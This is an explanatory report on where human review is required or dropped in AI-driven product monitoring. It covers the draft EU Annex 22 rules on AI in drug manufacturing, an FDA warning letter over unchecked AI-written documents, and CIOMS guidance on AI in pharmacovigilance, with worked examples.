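# Human review in AI-driven product monitoring: where it is required, where it is dropped, and what it costs

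## What AI product monitoring does and where a person can check it

AI-driven product monitoring means using an AI system to watch a product for defects, harm, outages or misuse. This can happen during manufacture, as when a camera and an image classifier inspect vials on a filling line, or after release. Drug companies use it to check reports of side effects, operators of online services use it to check error logs, and AI companies use it to check chatbot conversations.

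Many of these systems can also diagnose and repair the faults they detect, so the organisation has to decide how much they may do before a person checks. Monitoring is unsupervised when its results take effect without that check. In machine learning, unsupervised learning means finding patterns in unlabelled data. Monitoring can therefore be unsupervised even when it uses a classifier trained on labelled examples, and a person can still check every finding of a clustering program that used no labels.

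### Five steps from data to action

Monitoring can be broken into five steps: collecting data, flagging a possible problem, investigating it, deciding what to do, and acting. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google uses AI to keep its live services running, has four similar steps, which are monitoring, investigation, approval and actuation (carrying out the change). Its "monitoring" step covers both collecting and flagging. Separating them helps because incomplete data and a badly set alarm need different fixes.

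For example, a web shop might handle 10,000 payment attempts an hour. On an ordinary day about 1% fail, mostly because of expired cards and mistyped numbers. At 14:00 the shop's engineers release a new version of the checkout page, and the failure rate climbs to 4%. The monitoring system has been collecting the payment log, the list of recent releases and customers' complaints. At 14:05 it issues an alert, which flags the failure rate as abnormal. It then investigates and finds that the failures began within a minute of the release and that the bank's status page shows no problems. Next it selects a mitigation, an action that stops or limits a problem in a live service. Here the obvious choice is to undo the release. Finally it restores the old version, and the failure rate drops back to 1%.

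Nothing in this sequence strictly needs a person. The shop could put one at any step, with quite different effects.

| Step | What a person there does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Chooses the data sources and checks that they are complete | Gaps in the log come to light before an incident, so the check delays no repair |
| Flag | Reads each alert before it goes further | Fewer false alarms reach the engineers, and the real alerts reach them later |
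| Investigate | Tests the system's explanation against other evidence | The person may find that the bank, and not the release, is at fault |
| Decide | Approves or rejects undoing the release | The faulty version stays live until somebody answers |
| Act | Restores the old version by hand, or watches the software do it with a way to stop it | The person may notice a side effect, such as the loss of a security fix that came with the release |

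The faulty release causes 300 extra failed payments an hour (3% of 10,000), so if an engineer takes twenty minutes to answer at the fourth step, about 100 more payments fail. Undoing the wrong release also does harm, because customers lose whatever else it contained and the real fault continues.

For other products, the steps can take more or less time. On a filling line, the system flags a vial, decides to reject it and ejects it almost at once. In pharmacovigilance, which collects and assesses reports of harm from medicines, the investigation is the hard part. Experts often disagree on whether the evidence links a drug to an event, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by a working group at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

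### Misses and false alarms

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert with no real problem behind it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention two causes, new feature launches and ordinary shifts in traffic, which statistical software can easily misread as failures. A miss, or false negative, is a real problem that the system does not flag.

A person who sees only alerts can identify false alarms but not the faults the system missed. Suppose the web shop has 50 real payment faults in a year, and its system raises 100 alerts, of which 40 correspond to real faults. Engineers who check every alert will learn that 40 of the 100 were real, which gives the system a precision of 40%. They cannot work out its recall, the share of real faults it caught (40 out of 50, or 80%), because the ten missed faults triggered no alerts. CIOMS notes that in testing, too, people can estimate precision by checking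 everything a model highlights in a random sample, but they cannot estimate recall this way.

To find misses, someone has to check periods when the system raised no alert, which is slow work when faults are rare. If each alert and each fault takes up one hour, the year has 8,660 hours without an alert, and ten of them contain a fault. An engineer who reads the logs for 100 of those hours, picked at random, will find 0.12 faults on average. She would have to read about 870 hours to expect to find one. Rarity also makes overall accuracy nearly worthless as a measure, because a system that never raised an alert would be right for about 99.4% of the hours in the year. The imbalance is far greater in some drug safety tasks. CIOMS calculates that if a tenth of the reports in a database of one million have a single duplicate, the chance that a random pair are duplicates is one in ten million.

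So people look for misses in more targeted ways. If a model that sorts side-effect reports turns out to have overlooked serious ones, CIOMS suggests reviewing every report the model classed as non-serious until staff understand and fix the fault. A second source of information can also help. Google's Detectr groups complaints from social media, support tickets and forums to find outages that the company's ordinary measurements did not register. Some systems pass the cases they handle badly to a specialist, but those cases will not include misses the model made with high confidence.

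If the shop sets the alert to go off at a failure rate of 2% instead of 3%, it will have fewer misses but more false alarms. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. CIOMS notes that a missed duplicate report has little or no effect on patients, whereas late detection of a very serious side effect in a widely used drug could be a public health disaster.

Even a person who sees the right alert may not check it properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, sometimes despite correct information that contradicts it. An engineer who reads "probable cause: 14:00 release" may approve the mitigation without opening the bank's status page. The shop's records will then show a human approval, even though nobody has tested the diagnosis.

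### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for human involvement come from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which people commonly credit to the European Commission. The group behind them was formally independent: Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes it as an expert group that the Commission had set up, and dates the publication to 8 April 2019. CIOMS restates the three terms, which in the web shop would work out like this:

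- **Human in the loop:** people are able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. An engineer sees each proposed mitigation and can stop it before it takes effect.
- **Human on the loop:** people are able to intervene while designing the system and to monitor its operation. The system undoes releases by itself while an engineer watches and can step in.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The shop's managers might allow automatic mitigation at night and forbid it during the Christmas sales.

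A company can have all three at once, or its managers can be in command and decide to put nobody in the loop.

CIOMS warns that sources draw these distinctions differently. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observe that "human in the loop" sometimes refers to oversight of a model's training, which the 2019 definitions class as "on the loop". PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in drug manufacturing from an international body of medicines inspectorates, uses the phrase chiefly for an operator who makes the decision and uses the model's output as one input. This is a stronger arrangement than the 2019 definition requires, because no decision is made until the operator makes it, while the 2019 guidelines ask only that a person be able to intervene. A company's claim to have a human in the loop therefore doesn't establish whether each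 result waits for that person.

### Three kinds of rule

Similar confusion surrounds the rules themselves. People speak of a ban on unsupervised AI when the rule in question restricts something else.

The PIC/S draft excludes some kinds of model from critical uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses should not learn while in operation and should always give the same output for the same input, which rules out generative AI and large language models. A large language model would remain unacceptable even if a qualified inspector read every word it produced. For permitted models, the draft does not generally require a person to approve each verdict. The exclusion may not last. According to EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, an announcement for a meeting on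 30 June and 1 July 2026, the European Medicines Agency was asking experts what safeguards might allow the excluded models to be used.

A rule that a person must approve each result can apply to any model, however simple. Google has such a rule at L2, the middle of its five autonomy levels, where the software may carry out a repair only after a person has approved the plan. Under the PIC/S draft, a company may have to review or test every output when an operator makes decisions with the help of a model that the company has tested less thoroughly.

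A duty to make intervention possible is the weakest of the three for any single result. Dinstein and Kim cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which on their account requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee how they function. Such a duty governs the design of the system and the position of the people around it. Taken alone, it would let any number of results take effect without human intervention, as long as someone had the means to step in.

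If the web shop's monitoring runs on a large language model, a ban on such models would force the shop to buy another system. If the rule instead required a person to approve the system's actions, the shop could keep it but would have to pay someone to answer alerts overnight. If the rule required that a person be able to intervene, the shop would need a way to halt the software and someone who knows when to do so.

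### Reasons for and against review

One reason for a human check is accountability. When a mitigation goes wrong and loses an afternoon's orders, the shop's owners will want to know who made the decision, and they won't be satisfied to hear that the software did. Some errors are also so serious that they need to be caught before they take effect. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a wrong action by an AI agent in a live service can do wider damage than a human operator's mistake, and do it faster. Finally, a new model has no track record. CIOMS describes an approach in which people check a high percentage of outputs at first, then check fewer, or less deeply, as evidence of good performance builds up.

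However, human review causes delay, which the web shop can count in failed payments, and reviewers have to be paid. There may also be too much material for people to review at all. Google's engineers argue that human review of code cannot keep pace with the amount of code that machines now write, and the same applies to a service that produces millions of log entries an hour. Review also raises privacy concerns, because a person has to read a flagged conversation or a patient's report to check it.

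Reviewers also make mistakes. For example, Dinstein and Kim expect constant human intervention to cause more errors than it prevents in software that removes noise from photographs by fixed criteria. Attention is a harder problem, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists have studied this pattern, called the low prevalence effect, in visual search experiments. It is a particular problem for good systems, because as a model's errors become rarer, the person checking it becomes more likely to overlook the next one.

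## Drug manufacturing: Europe's draft ban on generative AI and an American warning letter

Europe's ban on generative AI in critical drug manufacturing is still a proposal. On 4 November 2026 the consultant Sachin Bhandari wrote in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft whose wording might change. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. In February EMA (2026) expected to publish by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June put publication in early 2027.

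Until then, AI in drug factories comes under Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. Both annexes are part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules that drug makers must follow. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, regulators last made substantive changes to Annex 11 in 2011 and did not write it with machine learning in mind.

### Which models the draft admits

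Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft with PIC/S. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the American and British medicines regulators sat in as observers. Ib Alstrup chaired the drafting group, according to ECA's *Data Integrity & IT Compliance Group Developments September through December 2025*. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The final text will also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers who export to the EU have to meet its GMP rules.

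PIC/S would allow only models that are both static (their parameters stay fixed during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S gives no reasons for these conditions in the draft, but they fit the way drug makers prove that a system works, which is called validation. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, in that test results are useful only if the system used later is close enough to the one that passed.

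Suppose a company tests a crack detector on Monday and it finds 99% of the cracks. If the detector's parameters are frozen, the result still applies on Friday, provided the images look much the same. A detector that kept learning might learn from a week of images taken through a dirty lens to treat specks as normal, and the 99% would then describe an earlier version of the model. Determinism also helps, because an inspector who reruns a disputed image will get the same verdict.

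A static, deterministic model can still be inaccurate. For example, a program that accepted every vial would meet both conditions. A deterministic model can also give different results for the same vial, since two photographs of it may differ slightly and count as different inputs.

Large language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer can switch off the random draw, and a company that holds the model's parameters can freeze them. The model would then come close to meeting both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it. Although PIC/S presents the exclusion of generative AI as a consequence of the two conditions, it also explicitly names generative AI and large language models as models that "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

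Companies may use generative AI in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff make sure that the output suits its purpose, which PIC/S calls human-in-the-loop. For example, a language model could draft a quiz for new employees. Other cases are harder to classify because the draft does not define a "direct" impact. When drug makers investigate deviations, which are departures from the approved process, a language model might summarise old deviation reports for the investigator or name the probable cause of a new deviation. The summary seems to affect the product only through the investigator's judgment. The stated cause could decide whether a batch goes on sale, although an investigator may review it first.

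The draft also does not mention agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps and use other software to do so. Drapeau expects companies to classify agents by their properties, so an agent built on a large language model would count as generative AI.

### Inspecting vials

A hypothetical company fills 100,000 vials a day. Its inspectors check each one for cracks, particles and misplaced stoppers, which takes about ten seconds per vial, or 278 hours of work a day. The company wants to use a camera and an image classifier instead, with a mechanical arm to remove rejected vials. The application is critical because a cracked vial can let in bacteria. The draft permits the classifier because it is a neural network with frozen parameters that always gives the same image the same score.

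The company must first describe the task and the images the classifier will receive, including rare variations, and divide the images into subgroups such as types of defect. An expert in the filling process must be responsible for this description. The company must also set acceptance criteria, the results the classifier has to reach in testing. Under section 4.3, these should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the company needs to know how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured this.

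The company therefore prepares 500 defective vials, mixes them with sound ones and has both the inspectors and the classifier examine them. It cannot reuse vials from the classifier's training, because the draft generally requires the final test to use different physical objects. Suppose the results are these:

| Defect | Vials in the test | Found by inspectors | Found by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
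| Crack | 200 | 190 (95%) | 198 (99%) |
| Particle | 200 | 140 (70%) | 130 (65%) |
| Misplaced stopper | 100 | 95 (95%) | 99 (99%) |
| All defects | 500 | 425 (85%) | 427 (85.4%) |

The classifier does slightly better than the inspectors overall and would meet a single criterion of 85%, but it does worse than they do on particles. Under section 4.2 the criteria "may differ" between subgroups, so the process expert who sets them must decide whether particles need their own. With only one overall figure, the company could install a machine that lets more particles through than its inspectors did.

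The sample is also too small to settle the question. With 200 vials containing particles, each of the two percentages has a margin of error of six or seven points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. The company would need about 2,000 such vials to reduce the margin to two points. The draft specifies no sample size but requires enough test data in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. The test must also cover false alarms, since a classifier that rejected every vial would find all 500 defects.

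During testing, the system must also record which features of an image contributed to its classification, for instance as a heat map laid over the photograph. Staff must review these features before the company approves the results. If the heat map marks the crack in a vial, the classifier has probably learned to detect cracks. But the classifier may fail when the lighting changes if the map instead marks a reflection that happened to appear on most of the cracked vials in the training set.

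Section 9 covers doubtful cases. The system should log a confidence score for each verdict in testing, where applicable, and use a threshold so that the model gives verdicts only when suitable. If confidence is very low, PIC/S wants the company to consider having the model flag the result as "undecided". The draft does not specify what happens to an undecided vial, so the company could eject it or give it to an inspector. If the classifier is undecided about 0.5% of vials, inspectors would have 500 a day to examine, which would take about 83 minutes.

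Once the classifier is running, the company must regularly monitor its performance and check that the incoming images still resemble those it was tested on. If the company buys vials from a new supplier, it has to document the change and evaluate whether the classifier needs retesting.

The draft bans a kind of model, but no clause requires anyone to approve individual verdicts of this fully tested classifier. It could accept and reject vials unsupervised, even though this is a critical application. Under the draft, people describe the task, set the criteria, review the test results and follow the classifier's performance over time.

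### Less testing, more review

The company may be unable to find 2,000 vials with particles. For models that have had less testing, Section 3.3 covers an arrangement in which the classifier marks suspected defects on a screen and an inspector decides. The description of the intended use must then include the inspector's responsibility, and the company has to monitor the inspector's training and consistency "like any other manual process". It might do this by slipping known defective vials into each shift and comparing how many each inspector finds.

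Under Section 10.5, the company should also keep records of this work. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, this "may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output". For the vials, that could bring back most of the 278 hours a day. The wording allows for less review but gives no figure or sampling rule, so a company proposing to check one verdict in twenty would have to justify that rate to its inspectorate.

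In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari interprets the two clauses together as allowing a company to test the model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer more. In his experience, documenting and monitoring the reviewer is harder, since software testing is familiar work for most teams and proving a reviewer's consistency is not.

He also gives an example in which review of every output failed. A client had built a tool that proposed a risk rating for each deviation report, and the quality team approved every rating. When Bhandari and the client later compared the ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It scored some of the site's deviations too low because the reports lacked words such as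 "sterile".

This account comes from one adviser, who gives no figures and doesn't name the client, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But it illustrates how a reviewer can read each item carefully and still miss a fault that only appears across a few hundred of them. Other clauses in the draft would probably have helped more. PIC/S lists geographical site among the characteristics by which a company may divide its test data, and a test on reports from the packaging site might have exposed the problem before anyone used the tool there. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at any site whose data was not used in training.

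### Why generative models are hard to validate

Drapeau discusses four of the draft's controls that are difficult to apply to a large language model. Together, these difficulties are a good account of what the ban's defenders could argue, though he does not consider them conclusive.

The draft requires test data to be independent of the training data. Most language models learned from text that the drug company did not assemble and cannot inspect. If the company tests such a model on deviation investigations, it cannot prove that the same cases, or near copies, were absent from the training text. The model may score well only because it has already seen them. The draft partly addresses this problem by allowing companies to collect test data after training has ended. Investigations written last month cannot have been in the training data of a model that its supplier finished a year ago, though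 older ones that read almost the same may have been.

Explanations are a harder problem. For a classifier, the draft suggests techniques such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the classifier's behavior around one prediction. If someone asks a language model why it approved a batch record, it generates more text, which may be plausible without describing the computation that led to the approval. Drapeau thinks a plausible explanation can be worse than none, because it creates confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

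The same gap affects confidence scores. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and these measure how likely each word is to come next, not whether the resulting statement is true. Suppose nearly every batch record contains the sentence "the steriliser reached 121 °C", but in one record the steriliser reached only 112 °C. A model summarising that record might still assign 121 a high probability and write it, because that is how the sentence usually ends. An "undecided" flag based on this probability would not catch the error.

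Finally, the company has to keep the tested model under its own control and detect unauthorised changes. When the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change its parameters, standing instructions or safety filters, perhaps without the customer noticing. This objection is weaker when the company runs the model on its own machines, where it can freeze the files as it would any other software.

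A company could reduce the problems with test data and supplier changes by choosing carefully where it gets the model and how it tests it. The problems with explanations and confidence come from how language models work, so a supplier contract will not remove them.

### The reply that people vary too

Drapeau answers that drug makers already depend on staff, who also give different outputs for the same input. Companies accept this variation and manage it by giving employees defined responsibilities and written procedures, qualifying them for particular tasks and monitoring their work. A named person answers for each important decision. Drapeau would assess the person and the AI system together in the same way.

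His model is the aseptic process simulation, a test of sterile filling. Operators carry out all the manual interventions that real production requires, but fill the containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug so that any microbes that get in can grow. The result applies to the room and the operators together. For AI, he proposes qualifying a reviewer for one version of one system, on one task and against criteria set in advance. If the supplier updates the system, the reviewer's qualification needs to be reassessed.

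The tests would have to check whether the reviewer can spot particular errors, such as an invented reference or a fact that the model has altered, while working at a realistic pace. A certificate for a course on AI risks would not show that.

Drapeau supports his view with sections 3.3 and 10.5, which require more assurance about the person when there is less assurance about the model. These sections reduce the testing required for models the draft allows, but they do not permit generative AI in critical applications, because the draft's scope already excludes language models from those uses. His argument is more convincing as a proposal for the final version than as an interpretation of the draft.

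The comparison with people also has limits, because thirty-five inspectors have bad days at different times and one may catch what another misses, while a model installed at ten factories has the same blind spot in all of them. Bhandari's client discovered this on a smaller scale. Drapeau concedes that a reviewer has to catch failures that may not be visible in the finished text, and that automation bias makes this harder.

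How well human review works also depends on what the system monitors. A quality manager can spend an hour on a deviation report, so a qualified reviewer might well be an adequate safeguard there. On a filling line, a vial passes about every second, and a person who has to confirm each verdict is effectively still doing the inspection. If generative AI requires a person at every decision, it will be of little use for continuous monitoring, even if regulators allow it.

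### What EMA asked the experts

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Many called for rules based on the risk of each use, and EMA found signs of support for allowing generative AI. Commenters also wanted a section on training data and bias. According to Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, the drafters had to decide whether to keep sorting models by deterministic or probabilistic output or to consider their impact on product quality and patient safety and how companies could reduce the risk (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Bioprocess Online, 2026).

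EMA discussed the question at its workshop on 30 June and 1 July, with an open session on the first day and a closed review by the drafting group on the second. The drafters worked on it with EMA's Quality Innovation Group, which leads the agency's work on AI in manufacturing, according to IFPMA (2026), a federation of drug companies. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists one representative of the European industry federation EFPIA for the opening comments and another for the first topic, how regulators could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models.

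Much of the rest concerned guardrails, controls placed around a model to block or flag bad output. In its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked how reliably guardrails can catch invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough, and when guardrails take so much work that a company should not use generative AI for the task.

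Drapeau infers from the two-day meeting about guardrails that regulators are willing to reconsider the technology, though he says this is his own reading and not EMA's statement. His guess is reasonable, but the questions are open enough for EMA to keep the ban for some applications and lift it for others.

If the final text allows language models in critical work, it could also require stricter human review. EMA asked what level and form of human-in-the-loop oversight companies would still need once guardrails are in place. Language model output may become the first in this part of the GMP guide that a person must review before it is used, however thoroughly the company has tested the model.

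### The Purolea letter

In the United States, a dispute about AI and human review has already led to enforcement. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The FDA's warning letter 320-26-58, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), is dated 2 April 2026.

Most of the warning letter concerns manufacturing failures unrelated to AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the building. Purolea had released products without testing each batch for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. Its quality unit, the department that must approve or reject what the factory does, had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

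Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, the templates that set out how to make each batch. The FDA replied that a company may use AI to help write such documents but must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules. The agency treated Purolea's failure to check them as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

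Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. Checking the agent's documents for mistakes would not necessarily have revealed this omission, because every sentence in them could have been correct. The reviewer had to know the law independently. The FDA's remedy therefore depends on a competent quality unit, and the agency advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant if it resumed production.

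The company had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, any output or recommendation from an AI agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the company's quality unit.

The FDA was writing to one company about AI that produced documents, and its examples were procedures and specifications. The letter contains nothing about live monitoring. Taken literally, "any output" would include a classifier's result for a vial, but it would be a stretch to read the letter as creating a general duty to approve every alert or vial rejection.

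It has more to do with the documents behind a monitoring system. If the vial company used a chatbot to write its inspection procedure or set the classifier's rejection limit, its quality unit would probably have to approve the result under the same regulation. The company would also need evidence that the inspection works. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, expects the FDA to require companies to validate software and algorithms for each specific GMP use.

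According to BioSpace, the letter is apparently the FDA's first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing, while NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth to mention AI. Both can be right, since the earlier letters may have mentioned AI without addressing its use in drug manufacturing. James Boiani, another lawyer quoted by BioSpace, sees a traditional case about a missing quality unit, with software as the cause. An attorney told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the letter does not mean the FDA opposes AI.

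The FDA and the European drafters might well have treated Purolea's documents differently. The FDA would have accepted specifications written by an AI agent if the quality unit had properly reviewed and approved them. The present wording of the draft Annex 22 does not settle whether that would be enough. An inspector could argue that a production record has a direct impact on product quality, so a company should not use generative AI to write one at all. The company could answer that the impact is indirect, because no one acts on the document until a person approves it.

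## Drug safety surveillance: when a person may be left out

The draft Annex 22 covers drug manufacturing. Once a drug is on sale, companies and regulators collect reports of suspected side effects under separate rules, called good pharmacovigilance practices, which apply whether or not they use AI. CIOMS has proposed that AI used in this work should always have some human oversight, but that an organisation may leave people out of a particular process if a risk assessment justifies it.

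The pressure to leave a person out comes largely from the number of reports. CIOMS describes a regulator that receives about 8,000 submissions a day, or 2.9 million a year, and whose software had screened more than 30 million by 30 July 2025. CIOMS doesn't name the regulator, but the review tool it describes belongs to the FDA, so the submissions almost certainly go to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). At ten minutes per submission, reviewing them all by hand would take 1,333 hours a day, or 167 people working eight hours each.

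### From one patient to a signal

Suppose a pharmacist in Lisbon writes to a drug company about a 54-year-old woman who went to hospital with liver damage three weeks after starting a new migraine drug. Staff translate the letter and extract details such as the drug, the dates and the symptoms. They enter these in a database as an individual case safety report and code the liver damage in MedDRA, a standard vocabulary of medical terms. They also look for duplicates, because the woman's doctor may have reported the same case. Since she needed hospital treatment, they classify the report as serious, which gives it priority for medical assessment.

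One report cannot show that the drug caused the damage, because the woman may also have hepatitis. Analysts therefore look for a signal, which is evidence that a drug may cause a particular effect and that someone should investigate. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the event and *b* is the number that do not, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of the migraine drug's 1,000 reports mention liver damage, against 5,000 of the 1,000,000 reports on other drugs, the ratio is 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. This would probably put the drug on an analyst's list, but it would not prove that the drug caused the damage, because people with migraine often take painkillers, some of which can harm the liver. Experts have to read the cases and compare them with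 trials, published studies and the drug's pharmacology.

Organisations have used calculations of this kind since the late 1990s to direct their experts' attention, and CIOMS counts them as a simple form of AI. A drug-event pair with a low ratio may never reach an expert by this route. Newer systems extend this sorting, which no person supervises, to work that people used to do on every report.

### What the CIOMS rule requires

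The World Health Organization and UNESCO founded CIOMS, a non-governmental organisation, in 1949, according to Durand's *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Its working group on AI brought together scientists from regulators, drug companies and universities. A public consultation in May and June 2025 drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* dates the final report's publication to 4 December 2025.

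The report is guidance and has no legal force. Its authors alone are responsible for its views, so a regulator whose employee helped write it has not necessarily adopted them. The group set out principles instead of detailed instructions because it expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly.

Under its rule on people, "some level of human oversight is always required". An organisation with nobody in or on the loop in a major or supporting process should justify this with a risk assessment and take steps to reduce the risk. These two parts seem to conflict, but the rule most likely means that people must remain in command. Managers would still decide whether to use the system and could withdraw it, even if nobody checked its results.

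CIOMS makes the rule harder to apply by using "on the loop" in two ways. Its chapter on oversight follows the 2019 European definition, in which people monitor the system's operation. In its summary, quoted in RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI*, a human on the loop checks a decision or result that the machine produced by itself. An engineer who watches only the daily totals from a duplicate-detection program would be on the loop under the European definition but not under the summary's. A cautious company would write the risk assessment either way.

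Unlike the draft Annex 22, the rule does not exclude any kind of model, although CIOMS advises particular caution with generative AI. The rule also does not list processes that always need a reviewer. The guidance requires companies to consider adding manual steps, with a person fully in control of the final output, where a system performs worse than people, cases are complex or ambiguous, or the risks are unacceptably high.

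### Placing tasks on the FDA's matrix

One of the methods CIOMS offers for the risk assessment comes from draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025. The guidance covers models whose results support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The developer defines the question the model will help answer, then describes how people will use its output and what other evidence they will have.

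The developer next separately rates model influence, which is the weight of the model's output compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. The risk rises as either increases.

CIOMS does not place particular tasks on the matrix, but its contrast between missed duplicates and very serious signals detected late suggests these ratings for the woman's case:

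| Error | Model influence | Decision consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses a duplicate, but an analyst later reads both reports | Low | Low | Low |
| The program misses a duplicate, and nobody reads the two reports together | High | Low | Low to medium |
| The program dismisses a real signal of liver failure, but experts also examine the cases | Low | High | Medium |
| The program dismisses the signal, and nobody else examines the cases | High | High | High |

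A missed duplicate usually has little effect. If one of the 20 liver reports is a duplicate, the ratio should be 3.8 instead of 4, and the drug would still be on the analyst's list. A missed signal can do far more harm. If a million people a year take the drug and one in 10,000 suffers liver failure, each month of delay means about eight more cases.

The table also shows how adding a person can lower the rated risk. But a reviewer reduces the model's influence only if she weighs other evidence. If she approves every dismissal without opening the cases, the model has as much influence as before, even though the process is now rated as less risky.

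The matrix omits how likely an error is and how easily someone would detect it, both of which CIOMS wants companies to consider. Detectability matters a great deal here because a wrongly dismissed signal may stay hidden until more patients come to harm, whereas a false signal reaches an expert who can reject it.

### Extracting data with a language model

Data extraction is a good candidate for automation because a person can compare the result with the original letter. In CIOMS's use case A, a drug company tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4. Software first converted the source documents into a uniform format. The model then filled in a template with hints about where to find each item. Finally, the software matched the answers to the database's permitted values. It also highlighted the extracted terms in a redacted copy of the source so people could check them.

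The company randomly assigned four experienced professionals to work either entirely by hand or with fields the model had already filled in. The model saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes a case, which implies that a case took roughly 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the model. Because only four people took part, differences in their working speed could account for part of the gap.

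On average, the model extracted 69.4 data points per case, and people had to correct 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. Match scores varied by source, ranging from 85% to 100% for reports from clinical studies but falling as low as 60% for patient support programmes and 67% for published literature, where the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The number of corrections excludes any errors that the reviewers missed.

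A person checked all of the model's output, so the company saved time without dropping human review. The highlighting probably helped, but it doesn't mark anything the model misses. If the model misses a second drug that the pharmacist mentions in the last paragraph of her letter, the reviewer will find it only by reading the whole letter, which uses up some of the 20 minutes saved.

Language models can also invent details, and CIOMS warns that a coherent invention may deceive the reviewer. It lists guardrails among the remedies, citing a 2025 paper by Hakim, Painter and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* on why language models need them in drug safety and similar medical work. For example, a guardrail might compare every drug name in the extracted data with the names in the letter. If the model wrote "metformin" where the pharmacist had written "metoprolol", the guardrail could block the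 entry. It would not detect a drug that the model had left out, or a correct name next to the wrong dose. This could relieve the reviewer of one kind of check, but she would still have to read the letter.

### Removing duplicates without a reviewer

Nobody could check every result in use case B, the regulator's system for finding duplicate reports, because 30 million reports form about 450 trillion possible pairs. The software first discards pairs that differ too much in features such as patient demographics. An algorithm then uses the structured fields and the written narrative to give each remaining pair two similarity scores.

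The software links pairs of reports that score above a threshold into networks, then divides the networks into closely connected groups. It picks the most representative report in each group as the reference case and flags the rest as duplicates, so that calculations such as the PRR can exclude them.

In an early study, the algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living sources. Its precision was 95% and 100% respectively, so when it called two reports duplicates it was nearly always right. Developers often combine the two measures into an F-measure:

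F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.85 for the vaccine reports and 0.23 for the biologics. After further work, the algorithm scored above 0.9 in some tests on drug reports, which requires both precision and recall to be above about 82%. Medical reviewers also labelled the duplicates in a set of 2,300 reports to validate the complete system. The system did better than the regulator's existing methods, and the regulator approved it for all old and new reports. CIOMS gives no figure for the time saved.

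Leaving people out is reasonable here because a missed duplicate has little consequence, but the software can also mistake two patients for one. Suppose a new drug has three reports of liver failure, and the software wrongly merges two of them. If the analysts' program ignores combinations with fewer than three reports, it will miss the signal. CIOMS therefore notes that an organisation may set a looser threshold for identifying duplicates when a person will review each one, and a more conservative threshold when software will remove them automatically.

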